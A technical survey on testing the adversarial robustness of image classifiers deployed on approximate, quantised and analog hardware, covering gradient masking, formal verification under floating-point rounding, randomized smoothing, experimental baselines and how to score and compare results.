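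### A multiplier that makes mistakes on purpose

Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues (2020), in *Defensive Approximation*, proposed using hardware errors as a defence. They designed an approximate multiplier that uses about half the energy of an exact one, and simulated networks that use it for convolutions, without retraining them.

The multiplier works on floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent and a string of significant digits called the mantissa. It computes the sign and exponent exactly, because errors there could ruin the network. It multiplies the mantissas much as people do on paper, by adding shifted rows, using many small circuits called full adders. An exact full adder takes two bits, A and B, and a carry, C, from its neighbour, and outputs their total, A + B + C, as a sum bit and a carry bit worth two. The approximate version just copies B to the sum bit and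 A to the carry bit, so its output is worth 2A + B.

The error is therefore A − C. The adder's result is one too high if A is 1 and C is 0, and one too low if A is 0 and C is 1. Across a whole multiplication, the errors usually make the product too large in absolute value. Guesmi and colleagues multiplied 100 million random pairs of numbers between −1 and 1, and this happened 96% of the time. Larger numbers generally produced larger errors. The error is always the same for a given pair of numbers.

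This reduced accuracy surprisingly little. LeNet-5, a small network for MNIST digits, fell from 97.93% to 97.67%, and AlexNet fell from 81% to 80% on CIFAR-10.

The researchers then built adversarial examples on the exact networks with eight attacks, including FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and two that use only labels. Between 1% and 28% of the examples also fooled the approximate LeNet-5, and between 12% and 38% fooled the approximate AlexNet. On CIFAR-10, they compared the multiplier with two other ways of reducing precision, 4-bit quantisation and bfloat16. Bfloat16 is a common 16-bit format that keeps the full range of exponents but shortens the mantissa. The table gives the percentage of successful examples that transferred.

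| Attack built on the exact network | Approximate multiplier | 4-bit network | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38 | 60 | 100 |
| PGD | 31 | 74 | 100 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17 | 68 | 100 |

Because these attacks were crafted in software, they mostly measure how much each network differs from the exact one. The bfloat16 network barely differed, and every example still fooled it. The Carlini-Wagner examples transferred worst to the approximate multiplier, probably because they lie just past the exact network's decision boundary.

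*DNNShield* (2022), which proposes a randomised defence, varied the confidence of adversarial examples by changing the κ setting in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Most approximation methods worked fairly well against examples of low and medium confidence, but methods with a fixed error rate were not enough against high-confidence ones.

Guesmi and colleagues also attacked the approximate network directly. Generating a single adversarial example in their simulation took five to six days, so they tried only two attacks on a limited number of MNIST images. Fooling the approximate network took larger changes than fooling the exact one, by an average of 1.23 for Carlini-Wagner and 5.12 for DeepFool, another minimum-change attack. This could mean that the approximate network is more robust, or that the attacks missed smaller changes that would have fooled it.

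They attribute the gain to the network's higher confidence. The gap between the probabilities of the top two classes was more than 0.8 for 74.5% of digits with the approximate multiplier, compared with fewer than 20% with the exact one. But inflated scores raise confidence without moving the decision boundary, and they shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. A multiplier that nearly always overshoots could plausibly inflate the scores in this way, and Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks show how convincing the resulting false robustness can be.

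### Signs of masking in the 2022 extension

Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues (2022), in *Defending with Errors*, applied the same design to bfloat16 numbers and ran parts of the simulation in parallel to speed it up. They attacked LeNet-5, AlexNet and VGG-11, a larger network for ImageNet, with FGSM and 40 steps of PGD. Replacing every multiplier lowered accuracy by 14 points on AlexNet and 26 on VGG-11. Keeping the first layer exact restored most of the lost accuracy, so they did this when attacking those two networks.

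On MNIST, the reported accuracy is 80% under FGSM and 85% under PGD at ε = 0.5. The second figure cannot be the network's robust accuracy. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform mid-grey, because black and white are each 0.5 away from it. The network must then give every image the same label, which will be right for roughly one digit in ten.

PGD also reduced accuracy less than FGSM, although it takes many steps and FGSM takes only one. The same happened on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.06, where accuracy was 80% under FGSM and 90% under PGD. The researchers found that the gradient was almost zero for the images on which the attack failed at every budget. They count this as part of the protection, because an attacker who multiplies ε by a zero gradient takes no step, but it protects only against attackers who depend on that gradient.

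They acknowledge that an adaptive attack should be possible, because the errors repeat for the same input and an attacker could replace the multiplier's derivative with that of a smooth function, but they did not try one. Square Attack on the approximate network and PGD with scaled scores would also have been useful tests.

An attacker could also simulate this multiplier with a small lookup table. A bfloat16 mantissa has seven stored bits and a leading 1 that never changes, so it can take only 128 values. A table of 128 × 128 = 16,384 products would reproduce every error exactly. A table for the 32-bit version would need about 70 trillion entries.

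### Does approximation defend in general?

*Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues, 2024) used such tables to test six versions of two other multiplier designs, DRUM and scaleTRIM. An 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so a table can store every product. The full set of tests took about four days even for ResNet-50. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which is similar to PGD.

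Compared with exact 8-bit multiplication, approximate multipliers raised accuracy under attack by 10 to 12 points in the best combinations of multiplier, attack and budget, and lowered it by 30 points in the worst. The 30-point drop came from a DRUM multiplier that keeps only three of the eight bits, which had also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy without an attack from 93.54% to 86.16%.

Many of these differences may be due to chance. The changes reported for LeNet-5 are 1.5625, 7.8125 and 10.9375 percentage points, which correspond exactly to 1, 5 and 7 images out of 64. If the test set was that small, the reported improvement of 1.5625 points comes from one image. The attack settings also raise doubts. The basic iterative method used a step of 0.2 even at budgets as small as 0.005, so each step would have moved the pixels from one limit of the allowed range to the other.

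The effect of approximation on robustness depends on the multiplier, and the larger gains in *Defensive Approximation* were measured against attacks that either did not account for the hardware or had poor gradients. These results therefore don't show that approximation reliably protects a network.

### A procedure for digital devices

Because the errors repeat, a tester can do most of the testing on a bit-exact emulation, a program that produces the same output as the chip, bit for bit.

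1. Obtain or write the emulation. It has to match the chip's scale factors, its treatment of sums that are too large, and its rule for ties. In the 4-bit example, the second input rounded up from 7.5 to 8. A chip that rounds ties down would store 7, and the margin would be 0.22 instead of 0.15.
2. Send several thousand inputs to the chip and the emulation, including some adversarial ones, and compare the output numbers as well as the labels. On an analog chip, a small difference is normal. Here, any difference means that the emulation has missed something.
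3. Attack the emulation, using approximate derivatives for the rounding steps. Run PGD with the scores rescaled, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, and Square Attack.
4. Run the finished images on the chip, and repeat some of them. The labels should match the emulation's every time.
5. Test transfer in both directions, by running examples built on the original network on the chip and examples built for the chip on the original.

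If adversarial examples built for the original network fool the chip more often than examples built for the chip itself, the direct attack has failed, as it did on the binary networks. The tester should count an image as robust only if the chip labels it correctly under both attacks.

Testing whether attacks made for the chip also fool the original model shows whether the original can stand in for the device. In experiments by Hao and colleagues on ResNet50, PGD fooled the 8-bit model on 98.7% of images. Only about 58% of the images fooled both models, while 40.8% fooled only the 8-bit model, so a robustness figure for one would be a poor substitute for a test of the other.

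Some manufacturers don't publish enough about their chips for anyone to write an exact emulation. The tester then has to query the chip and can use a software copy for approximate gradients, as in the face-recognition test. One query per image is enough, since the chip always gives the same output for the same image. But a chip that reports its scores in 8 bits has only 256 possible values for each score, and many small changes to an image will leave all the scores the same. Those queries give Square Attack no useful information, so it may need more queries than it would on a floating-point network.

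## What a formal robustness proof says about a deployed model

An adversarial example may exist even when every attack fails to find one. Formal verification tries to rule this out by proving that no input within the budget changes the label. But the proof applies to a mathematical function, usually the network computed with exact real numbers. Even the ideal model differs slightly from that function, because floating-point arithmetic rounds.

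### How a verifier works

For the four-weight classifier, the FGSM calculation is already a proof, because no other change within the budget lowers a linear classifier's margin further.

For a network with hidden layers, the simplest method is interval bound propagation, which sends a range through the network instead of a single number. With ε = 0.05, an input of 0.4 can lie anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45, so a weight of 0.5 turns it into a contribution between 0.175 and 0.225. Adding these ranges gives a range for each unit in the first layer, and the verifier repeats the process through the remaining layers. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, the image is proven robust.

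The ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the units as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Better methods track how each unit depends on the inputs.

A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. Bound propagation is incomplete because its wide ranges can prevent it from certifying an image that is robust. A complete verifier is much slower. It translates the network into constraints for an optimisation program, which either proves robustness or returns a counterexample.

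### Addition that depends on the order

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, the available numbers are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. Therefore

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

Each unit of a neural network may add up thousands of products. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together, and on a parallel processor it can change between runs. The resulting differences in output are usually tiny and matter only for inputs extremely close to the decision boundary, but an attacker can look for such inputs.

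### Images that defeat a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this with small, adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which certified 94.63% of MNIST images at ε = 0.1 and 44.73% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255. From each set they took 32 certified images and treated each one as follows:

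1. Darken the image until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find the input within the budget where the correct class has the smallest lead. The lead is now close to zero.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that input, run it on the actual software, and keep the changes that reduce the lead.

If the software mislabels the result, the certificate for the darkened image is false. The table shows how many of the 32 images produced a mislabeled result on five implementations of the same network.

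| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, was the easiest to attack. Many attempts failed at the second step because the verifier ran out of time before finding an input close enough to the boundary. The attack worked in all 35 cases where the remaining lead on the actual software was below 0.00000083.

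The experiment used specially darkened images, so it doesn't show that ordinary photographs are at risk from rounding. But the simulated analog chip that Rasch and colleagues calibrated had errors of about 15% per multiplication, and errors of that size can affect images much further from the decision boundary.

An incomplete verifier can be safer here because its wide ranges leave some margin for error. CROWN, a bound-propagation method, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could get a false certificate from it only with a network they had built for the purpose. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes rounding attacks that broke certificates for a neural network in up to 15% of attempts, even though the certificates were conservative.

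To allow for rounding errors, one could verify a network at ε = 0.1 and claim robustness only at 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nobody has shown how far an unsound verifier's answer can be from the truth. Whoever supplies the network could also scale its scores to magnify the rounding errors.

### Networks that misbehave in one environment

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, consider a dishonest supplier of this kind. They define a deployment environment as everything that affects the computed numbers, including the number format, hardware, software optimisations, order of operations and any randomness. If the environment is random, one input can produce several outputs, and a proof about the deployed network has to cover all of them.

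Existing verifiers, even those that handle rounding carefully, can miss the answer that a processor gives. Interval arithmetic rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so its range always contains the exact answer, but a processor that adds the numbers in a different order can get a result outside that range. For example, adding 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 from left to right needs no rounding in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the range is the single number 16,777,218. A processor that starts with the large number rounds away each 1 and gets 16,777,216.

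The researchers used this effect to build backdoors into an MNIST network. One extra unit computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They connected the unit so that one of these results moves every score to the next class. One version of the network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit, and another had these accuracies reversed.

The outputs of three more networks, Order1 to Order3, depended on the order of addition. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, Order1 scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

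Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, including MIPVerify and two successors of CROWN, in ten configurations on 100 images. A verifier that covered every environment would have certified none of them, because each network mislabels nearly every image in some possible environment. All ten configurations passed this test on Order1, but six failed on Order2. On Order3 and the precision backdoor, all ten failed and certified between 94% and 97% of the images, about as many as for the network without a backdoor.

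The backdoors need enormous weights, which an inspector would notice, and Order3 did not misbehave in any of the eight environments tested. The results show that a proof is no protection against a malicious supplier who knows where the network will run, but they don't measure how often proofs fail for honestly trained networks.

According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is sound for a deterministic device if it follows the device's exact order of operations, precision and rounding. Integer arithmetic makes this easier, since the order of addition doesn't matter unless a running total exceeds the available range. Low-precision digital chips are therefore the most promising for a proof, and the verifier can work on a bit-exact emulation of the chip. For floating-point hardware, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness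 Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) address how to verify the rounded computation itself.

### A guarantee from voting

Randomised smoothing, the defence that Lucas and colleagues tested with repeated attempts, gives a guarantee without analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, let any classifier f vote on copies of the image, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every input value. If the winning class has probability p > ½ on each copy, then no change to the image with an L2 length below

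R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of an image overlap with those of a slightly changed image, so f's votes on the two sets can't differ much. In the worst case, f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If 90% of the copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the image, and the attacker has to move the image that far to bring the vote down to 50%.

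With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives a change of length 55.4ε, so this radius guarantees robustness only up to an ε of about 1.5/255.

The tester has to estimate p by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winner and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Even if all the votes agree, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ with 100,000 votes, or about 2.5σ with 1,000.

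Randomized smoothing works on large networks. On ImageNet, it certified 49% of images against changes of length 0.5, at a time when no complete verifier had handled networks with more than about 100,000 units. But *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) found that the settings that certify large radii differ considerably from those that stop black-box attacks in practice while preserving accuracy.

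Floating-point rounding can also break a randomized smoothing proof. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier for a single number *x* that checks whether (*x* − *a*) + *a* gives back exactly *x*, with *a* = 210/255. When *x* is *a* plus noise, the check nearly always succeeds because *x* was already rounded when *a* was added to the noise. When *x* is 0 plus noise, it succeeds only 46% of the time. Smoothing certified that the label stays the same within 1.26 of *a*, but the label is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

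They fix this by drawing the noisy pixel values directly as whole numbers instead of adding noise and then rounding. This adds almost no computing time if the tester reuses the noise for all images. The ordinary networks they tested kept nearly the same certified radii, so the old method probably wasn't very misleading about those networks.

### Could a chip supply the noise?

The theorem by Cohen and colleagues allows the classifier f to be random, so f can be an analog chip. A tester can add known noise to copies of an image in software, run them through the chip and count the votes. The certificate then applies to a vote by that chip, with all its fixed errors and read noise, so the tester doesn't need a simulator.

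The certificate requires each vote to be independent of the earlier ones. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another afterwards. Drift in the chip is a milder version of the same problem, so a certificate measured today may not hold next month. Measuring it is also slow. Collecting 100,000 votes for one image takes 100 seconds at one millisecond per run, and nearly three hours at 0.1 seconds per run.

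Users also have to run the model many times on each input and take a majority vote, because the guarantee doesn't cover a single run. With 100 noisy copies of each image, one of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. One hundred runs per answer would also use up most or all of the energy that a crossbar is projected to save compared with a single run on a digital processor.

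Using the chip's own read noise in place of the added noise is much harder. The theorem needs noise on the input, but read noise enters at the weights and column currents of every layer. A tester can get around this particular problem if the first layer's outputs have suitable noise, by applying the theorem to the rest of the network and dividing the radius by the largest factor by which the first layer can stretch a change to the image.

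But the noise also has to follow the same known distribution before and after the attack. When conductances flicker, the error in the current grows with the input voltages, so an attacker who changes the image also changes the noise. Temperature also changes the noise, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* describes a training method to cope with such variation. Voráček and Hein would not base a proof even on the standard software for generating Gaussian noise.

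Read noise may also be too weak to be useful. Suppose it had the same effect as input noise with σ = 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps out of 255. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the certified radius on CIFAR-10 would be 0.038. That guarantees robustness to a change of less than a fifth of one brightness step per value.

No published work seems to derive a smoothing certificate from an analog chip's own noise. Lammie and colleagues' evidence that noise on their chip has a protective effect comes from attacks, not from a proof.

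### Carrying a proof over to a device

A proof for the ideal model also holds for a device if, for every input within the budget, their margins differ by less than the proven margin. The 4-bit version of the four-weight classifier fails this condition at ε = 0.07. The ideal model's proven margin there is 0.025, but the 4-bit version's margin on the attacked input is 0.045 lower.

Measuring the difference on test images can't establish the condition, because the largest difference may occur on an input that nobody tested. If the device has Gaussian read noise, the difference has no upper bound, so a proof can at best hold with a stated probability.

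The alternative is to include the hardware's errors in the proof. Suppose every weight on a chip is guaranteed to be within 0.05 of its target, and everything else is exact. The lowest possible margin of the four-weight classifier is then

0.115 − 2.40ε

which stays positive up to an ε of about 0.048, compared with 0.08 for exact weights. The budget is smaller, but the proof covers every chip within that tolerance.

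*Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) applies this idea to analog circuits. It models how manufacturing variation affects each neuron's transistors, then computes a region that contains every possible output of each layer. On three classification tasks, the computation took a few seconds on a home computer, while random simulation took up to a day for one MNIST network. The method doesn't yet account for read noise or mismatch between components on a chip.

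Verification under weight changes is still unusual. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that verification research changes the input, while device variation and quantisation change the weights. It also proves that checking safety under weight changes is, in the worst case, as hard as deciding whether a formula made of polynomial inequalities holds for all real numbers.

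Without a bound on the hardware's errors, a proof for the ideal model does not establish even a lower limit on the device's robustness. The proof is still useful for checking an evaluation. If an attack on the ideal model finds an adversarial example inside the certified budget, there is an error in the attack code, the verifier or the arithmetic, and the tester should find out which before testing the chip.

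## Choosing baselines and scoring the results

Designers usually retrain a network with simulated hardware errors before loading it onto a device, so the deployed network differs from the original software version in both its weights and its hardware. If a tester uses the original as the baseline and the deployed network withstands attacks better, either change could be the reason.

Retraining a network for hardware can change it considerably. When retraining, Rasch and colleagues included every error they expected from their hardware, such as limited signal ranges, system noise and converter rounding, and drew new weight errors for each small batch of training images. Researchers also add noise during training to defend against adversarial examples, without any special hardware. When Lammie and colleagues retrained their network for a phase-change memory chip, it became harder to attack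 even in floating-point software.

### The comparison ladder

A tester can separate the effects of training and hardware by attacking a series of models that change step by step from the original network to the device. Lammie and colleagues compared five platforms in a similar way.

| Rung | What the tester attacks | What this step adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original model | The network before retraining, in floating point | |
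| 2. Retrained model in software | The weights meant for the device, in floating point, with all simulated errors switched off | Training |
| 3. Quantised model | The same weights, with the device's rounding | Rounding |
| 4. Device simulator | The same again, with simulated programming errors, noise, wire resistance and drift | The analog errors that the designers modelled |
| 5. Device | The chip | Whatever the simulator omits or gets wrong |

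Suppose the robust accuracies on the five rungs are 20%, 34%, 35%, 38% and 37%. The device beats the original model by 17 points, but 14 of those come from retraining and only three from the hardware. Retraining also gives the network extra training time, so a careful tester trains the original for just as long without simulated errors and uses that version as a second baseline.

The tester has to build a new attack for each model being compared, because examples built for one model may not transfer to another. The images, budget and attack settings should be the same for every model. If the device is too slow for a full attack, the tester can run a shorter one on every model and add the full attack where possible.

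The third baseline is necessary because the effect of rounding on robustness is hard to predict. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* cites some studies in which robustness rises and falls as the number of bits changes, and others in which moderate rounding improves it.

This rung can also expose a bad attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends removing the parts of a system meant to defend it and attacking what is left. If the remainder still looks robust, the attack is probably failing. Designers round numbers to save energy rather than to stop attacks, so a large jump in robustness between the second and third rungs should make a tester suspect gradient masking.

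If the baseline comes from another paper, the tester should use the lowest accuracy anyone has since reduced that model to. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence with a reported accuracy of 99% that later work reduced to 80%, in which case new comparisons should use 80%.

The ladder measures the hardware's effect only on the retrained network. The same hardware might help the original network more, or hurt it. The tester can find out by also loading the original weights onto the device.

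### Training with simulated faults

In *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024) compared differently trained networks on the same faulty hardware. They simulated a small network with 784 inputs, 32 hidden units and 10 outputs, which classified greyscale pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Each weight was the difference between the conductances of two memristors, which are resistive memory cells. In some simulations, 10% or 20% of the memristors were permanently stuck in their lowest-conductance state.

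Faults at these rates affect many weights. If each weight uses two memristors and 20% of the memristors are stuck, 36% of the weights have at least one fault. A fault can delete a weight, but it can also turn a zero weight into a large one. In the paper's example mapping, both memristors sit at mid-range when the weight is zero. If the positive one then sticks at its lowest level, the weight becomes negative, with half the magnitude of the largest weight in the network.

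Joksas and colleagues built their FGSM attack on a model without faults. Among networks with ordinary training, those with more stuck memristors were less accurate without an attack, but the gap closed as the attack budget grew. They suggest that the attack fitted the faulty networks less well. Accuracy also has a floor, so the gap would have closed eventually anyway.

They then trained a network with a new random 20% of its memristors stuck at every training step. On simulated hardware with 20% stuck, this network was more accurate than the ordinary one both without an attack and as the attack grew stronger. The training didn't have to match the hardware exactly. On hardware with 10% of memristors stuck, training with 20% stuck worked better than training with 10%.

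The hardware was the same for both networks, so the whole difference came from training. But the comparisons that Joksas and colleagues describe all run the fault-trained networks on faulty hardware. Training may have made the network resist adversarial changes, or it may only have repaired the damage from the faults, which would raise accuracy at every budget. The researchers favour the first explanation because random faults during training resemble the noise used in software defences. Running the fault-trained network without faults would have tested that explanation. The experiment also doesn't measure the benefit against PGD or against an attacker who knows which memristors are stuck.

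### Adversarial training on faulty hardware

The hardware's effect can depend on how a network was trained. As described earlier, Tao and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks lost more ordinary accuracy on simulated crossbars than other networks. The table gives their results for a 10-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows percent accuracy in software, then on the crossbar with a non-ideality factor (NF) of 0.26. The attack was 50-step PGD, crafted in software.

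| Training | No attack | PGD, ε = 2/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.85 → 86.51 | 1.02 → 6.53 | about 0 → about 0 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 84.55 → 75.98 | 69.42 → 66.26 | 16.20 → 27.79 |
| Adversarial, ε = 6/255 | 75.22 → 69.27 | 67.25 → 62.88 | 37.69 → 42.20 |

At a budget of 2/255, the network in the second row classifies 66.26% of images correctly on the crossbar, and the ordinary network in software classifies 1.02%. Training added 68.4 points and the crossbar removed 3.2, for a net gain of about 65 points. Someone who compared only the two accuracies might wrongly credit the crossbar with part of that gain.

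At this budget, the crossbar raised the ordinary network's accuracy but lowered the accuracy of both adversarially trained networks. At 8/255, it raised their accuracy too. A single figure for the hardware's effect would therefore be misleading, and each trained network needs its own software baseline and testing at several budgets.

Hardware can change which network is best. Under Square Attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a network trained at 6/255 beat one trained at 2/255 in software, by 32.85% to 30.48%. On the crossbar with an NF of 0.26, the network trained at 2/255 won by 36.99% to 28.85%. These attacks did not account for the hardware, and attacks that do might change the order again. Carlini and colleagues consider testing a defence against attackers who don't know about it to be of very limited use.

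As a useful extra baseline, Tao and colleagues also ran the networks in software with Gaussian noise added to each layer, matching the mean and spread of the crossbar's errors. For the network trained at 2/255, accuracy under PGD rose by at most 4.85 points, compared with 11.59 on the crossbar. They conclude that the crossbar's errors have protective properties that random noise lacks. But the attacker knew about neither the noise nor the crossbar, so the crossbar's errors may simply have made the attack transfer less well.

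In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (August 2026), Dangarikar and Merkel found a similar weakness with a different kind of fault. Here, a stuck weight is exactly zero, and the faults occur after training. They trained small networks with three convolutional layers on MNIST for ten epochs, then trained some of them for another five epochs on a mixture of ordinary images and PGD examples with ε = 0.3. They then set more and more weights to zero, and repeated the experiment with five random initialisations.

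The adversarially trained networks began to lose ordinary accuracy at lower fault rates than the others, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights were stuck. The next table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy, in percent, across the five adversarially trained networks.

| Stuck weights | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35 ± 0.16 | 91.17 ± 0.92 |
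| 40% | 70.41 ± 31.10 | 60.47 ± 29.54 |
| 80% | 11.80 ± 0.39 | 11.33 ± 0.22 |

In the middle row, the result depends heavily on which weights fail. The average of 70.41% comes from only five networks with a standard deviation of 31 points, so it is uncertain by nearly 40 points either way.

Dangarikar and Merkel also pruned some of the networks and retrained them. With 40% of the remaining weights stuck and no attack, networks with 40% of their weights pruned averaged 93.60% accuracy, compared with 70.41% for unpruned networks and 72.36% for those with 80% pruned. The researchers see no consistent effect of pruning here and describe their results as trends only.

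They suggest that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images, and that faults push it back. Their experiment doesn't confirm this, and the adversarially trained networks trained for five more epochs than the others. Still, Tao and colleagues found a similar loss with different networks, images and errors. Designers who plan to combine adversarial training with faulty hardware should measure the combination directly.

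### What each score hides

Robust accuracy counts every test image. The attack success rate counts only the images that the device classified correctly before the attack, and gives the share of them that it gets wrong afterwards. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image has to be classified correctly, so a report should state which definition it uses.

The two scores can disagree about whether hardware helps. In the first table from Tao and colleagues, the network trained at 2/255 lost robust accuracy on the crossbar under the weaker attack, from 69.42% to 66.26%. Suppose that every image it got wrong without an attack stayed wrong under attack. The success rates are then

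software: 1 − 69.42/84.55 = 17.9%
crossbar: 1 − 66.26/75.98 = 12.8%

By this score, the crossbar made the network more robust.

The crossbar misclassified an extra 8.57% of the images before any attack. Many of these were probably close to the decision boundary, where the attack would have succeeded. The success rate excludes them, so a device's mistakes on the easiest targets can improve its score. Robust accuracy counts them as failures, but doesn't show whether the attack or the hardware caused each failure.

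This distortion matters most when attacks seldom succeed. Suppose a network classifies 900 images correctly and an attack fools it on 90 of them, a success rate of 10%. If a device misclassifies 45 of those 90 without an attack, those 45 no longer count, which leaves 45 successes out of 855 images, or 5.3%. If the attack had fooled the network on 810 images, the same 45 mistakes would have lowered the success rate only from 90% to 89.5%.

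Lammie and colleagues chose the success rate so that they could compare platforms with different accuracies, and checked whether it depended on accuracy. As their network's accuracy rose from 64% to 88% during training, PGD's success rate stayed between 85.3% and 86.3%, and the one-pixel attack's between 64.0% and 65.2%. Only a barely trained network, with 22% accuracy, gave clearly different results. These results support using the success rate to compare platforms under strong attacks. They are weaker evidence for attacks with small budgets, and a half-trained network may not behave like a fully trained one with hardware errors.

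Like adversarial loss, the success rate can make a ruined network look robust. PGD lowered the accuracy of Dangarikar and Merkel's networks with 80% of their weights stuck only from 11.80% to 11.33%. Under the same assumption as before, its success rate was 4% on these networks, compared with 7% on the networks without faults.

It is safest to publish four counts for each test: images classified correctly both before and under attack, correctly only before, correctly only under attack, and misclassified both times. Readers can then calculate either score. A tester can also compare all the rungs on the images that every rung classifies correctly without an attack. This gives each rung the same starting point, but it selects easier images, so the result isn't the robust accuracy for the whole test set.

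### Failures that noise would have caused anyway

On a noisy device, noise causes some of the errors that are counted as successful attacks. In a hypothetical test, a device classifies 850 of 1,000 unattacked images correctly. Under attack, it gets 400 of those 850 wrong, so the success rate is 47%. When the tester reruns the unattacked images, the device gets 30 of the 850 wrong, or 3.5%. Those 30 would have counted as successful attacks even if the attacker had changed nothing.

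The second clean run works like the placebo group in a drug trial. The attack raised the error rate on these images from 3.5% to 47%, so about 43.5 percentage points are due to the attack. The correction is small here but would be large for a weaker attack. If the device misclassified only 45 of the 850 images under attack, the success rate would be 5.3%, and noise would account for about two thirds of it.

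A stable accuracy doesn't rule this problem out. Suppose 28 of the 150 images that were wrong at first are right on the second run. The device now classifies 848 images correctly, so its accuracy has changed by only 0.2 points, even though 58 images have switched between right and wrong.

Measurements on real analog chips show the same contrast. In *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025) tested a small classifier that stores its weights as capacitances. They ran 4,078 images of arrows ten times on each of five chips, without attacks. On each chip, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was below 0.14 percentage points. But for 9.7% of the images, at least one of the 50 runs gave a different answer from the software model.

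These were mostly images for which the software predicted a close decision. Each neuron on the chip compares two voltages, and its output depends on which is higher. Among the neurons that gave a wrong output, the predicted difference was below 30 millivolts in 89% of cases, and the chip's voltage differences were off by about 18 millivolts on average. An adversarial change pushes an image towards such close decisions, so noise may cause more errors on attacked images than on clean ones.

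Averaging the score over ten runs of each input makes it steadier but doesn't remove the errors that noise causes. The tester also has to apply the same scoring rule to clean and attacked images. Counting an image as fooled if any of the ten runs is wrong measures the risk from repeated attempts, and would make even unattacked images look vulnerable.

### How uncertain a score is

A score from a limited number of images is an estimate for all the images the device might see. If a share p of n independent images is classified correctly, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

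p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score near 50%, the interval is about ±10 points with 100 images, ±3 with 1,000 and ±1 with 10,000. The success rate in the invented test is a share of 850 images, so its interval is ±3.4 points, slightly wider than with 1,000.

The number of test images affects whether a difference in accuracy could be chance. In one test on CIFAR-100, Tao and colleagues report that a crossbar raised accuracy under attack from 44.43% to 47.57%, a gain of 3.14 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,000 images, a gap of up to 4.4 points could easily be chance. With 10,000 images in each set, the limit would be 1.4 points. The results table lists 1,000 images, but a single count out of 1,000 can't produce 44.43%, so the 1,000 may be a misprint.

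Testing every model on the same images makes comparisons much more precise, because only the images on which two models differ affect the result. Suppose that of 1,000 attacked images, the device alone classifies 40 correctly and the simulator alone classifies 20 correctly. The device's accuracy is then 2 points higher, with a confidence interval of about ±1.5 points. If the two scores were treated as separate samples, the interval would be ±4.4 points for accuracies near 50%, too wide to detect the difference.

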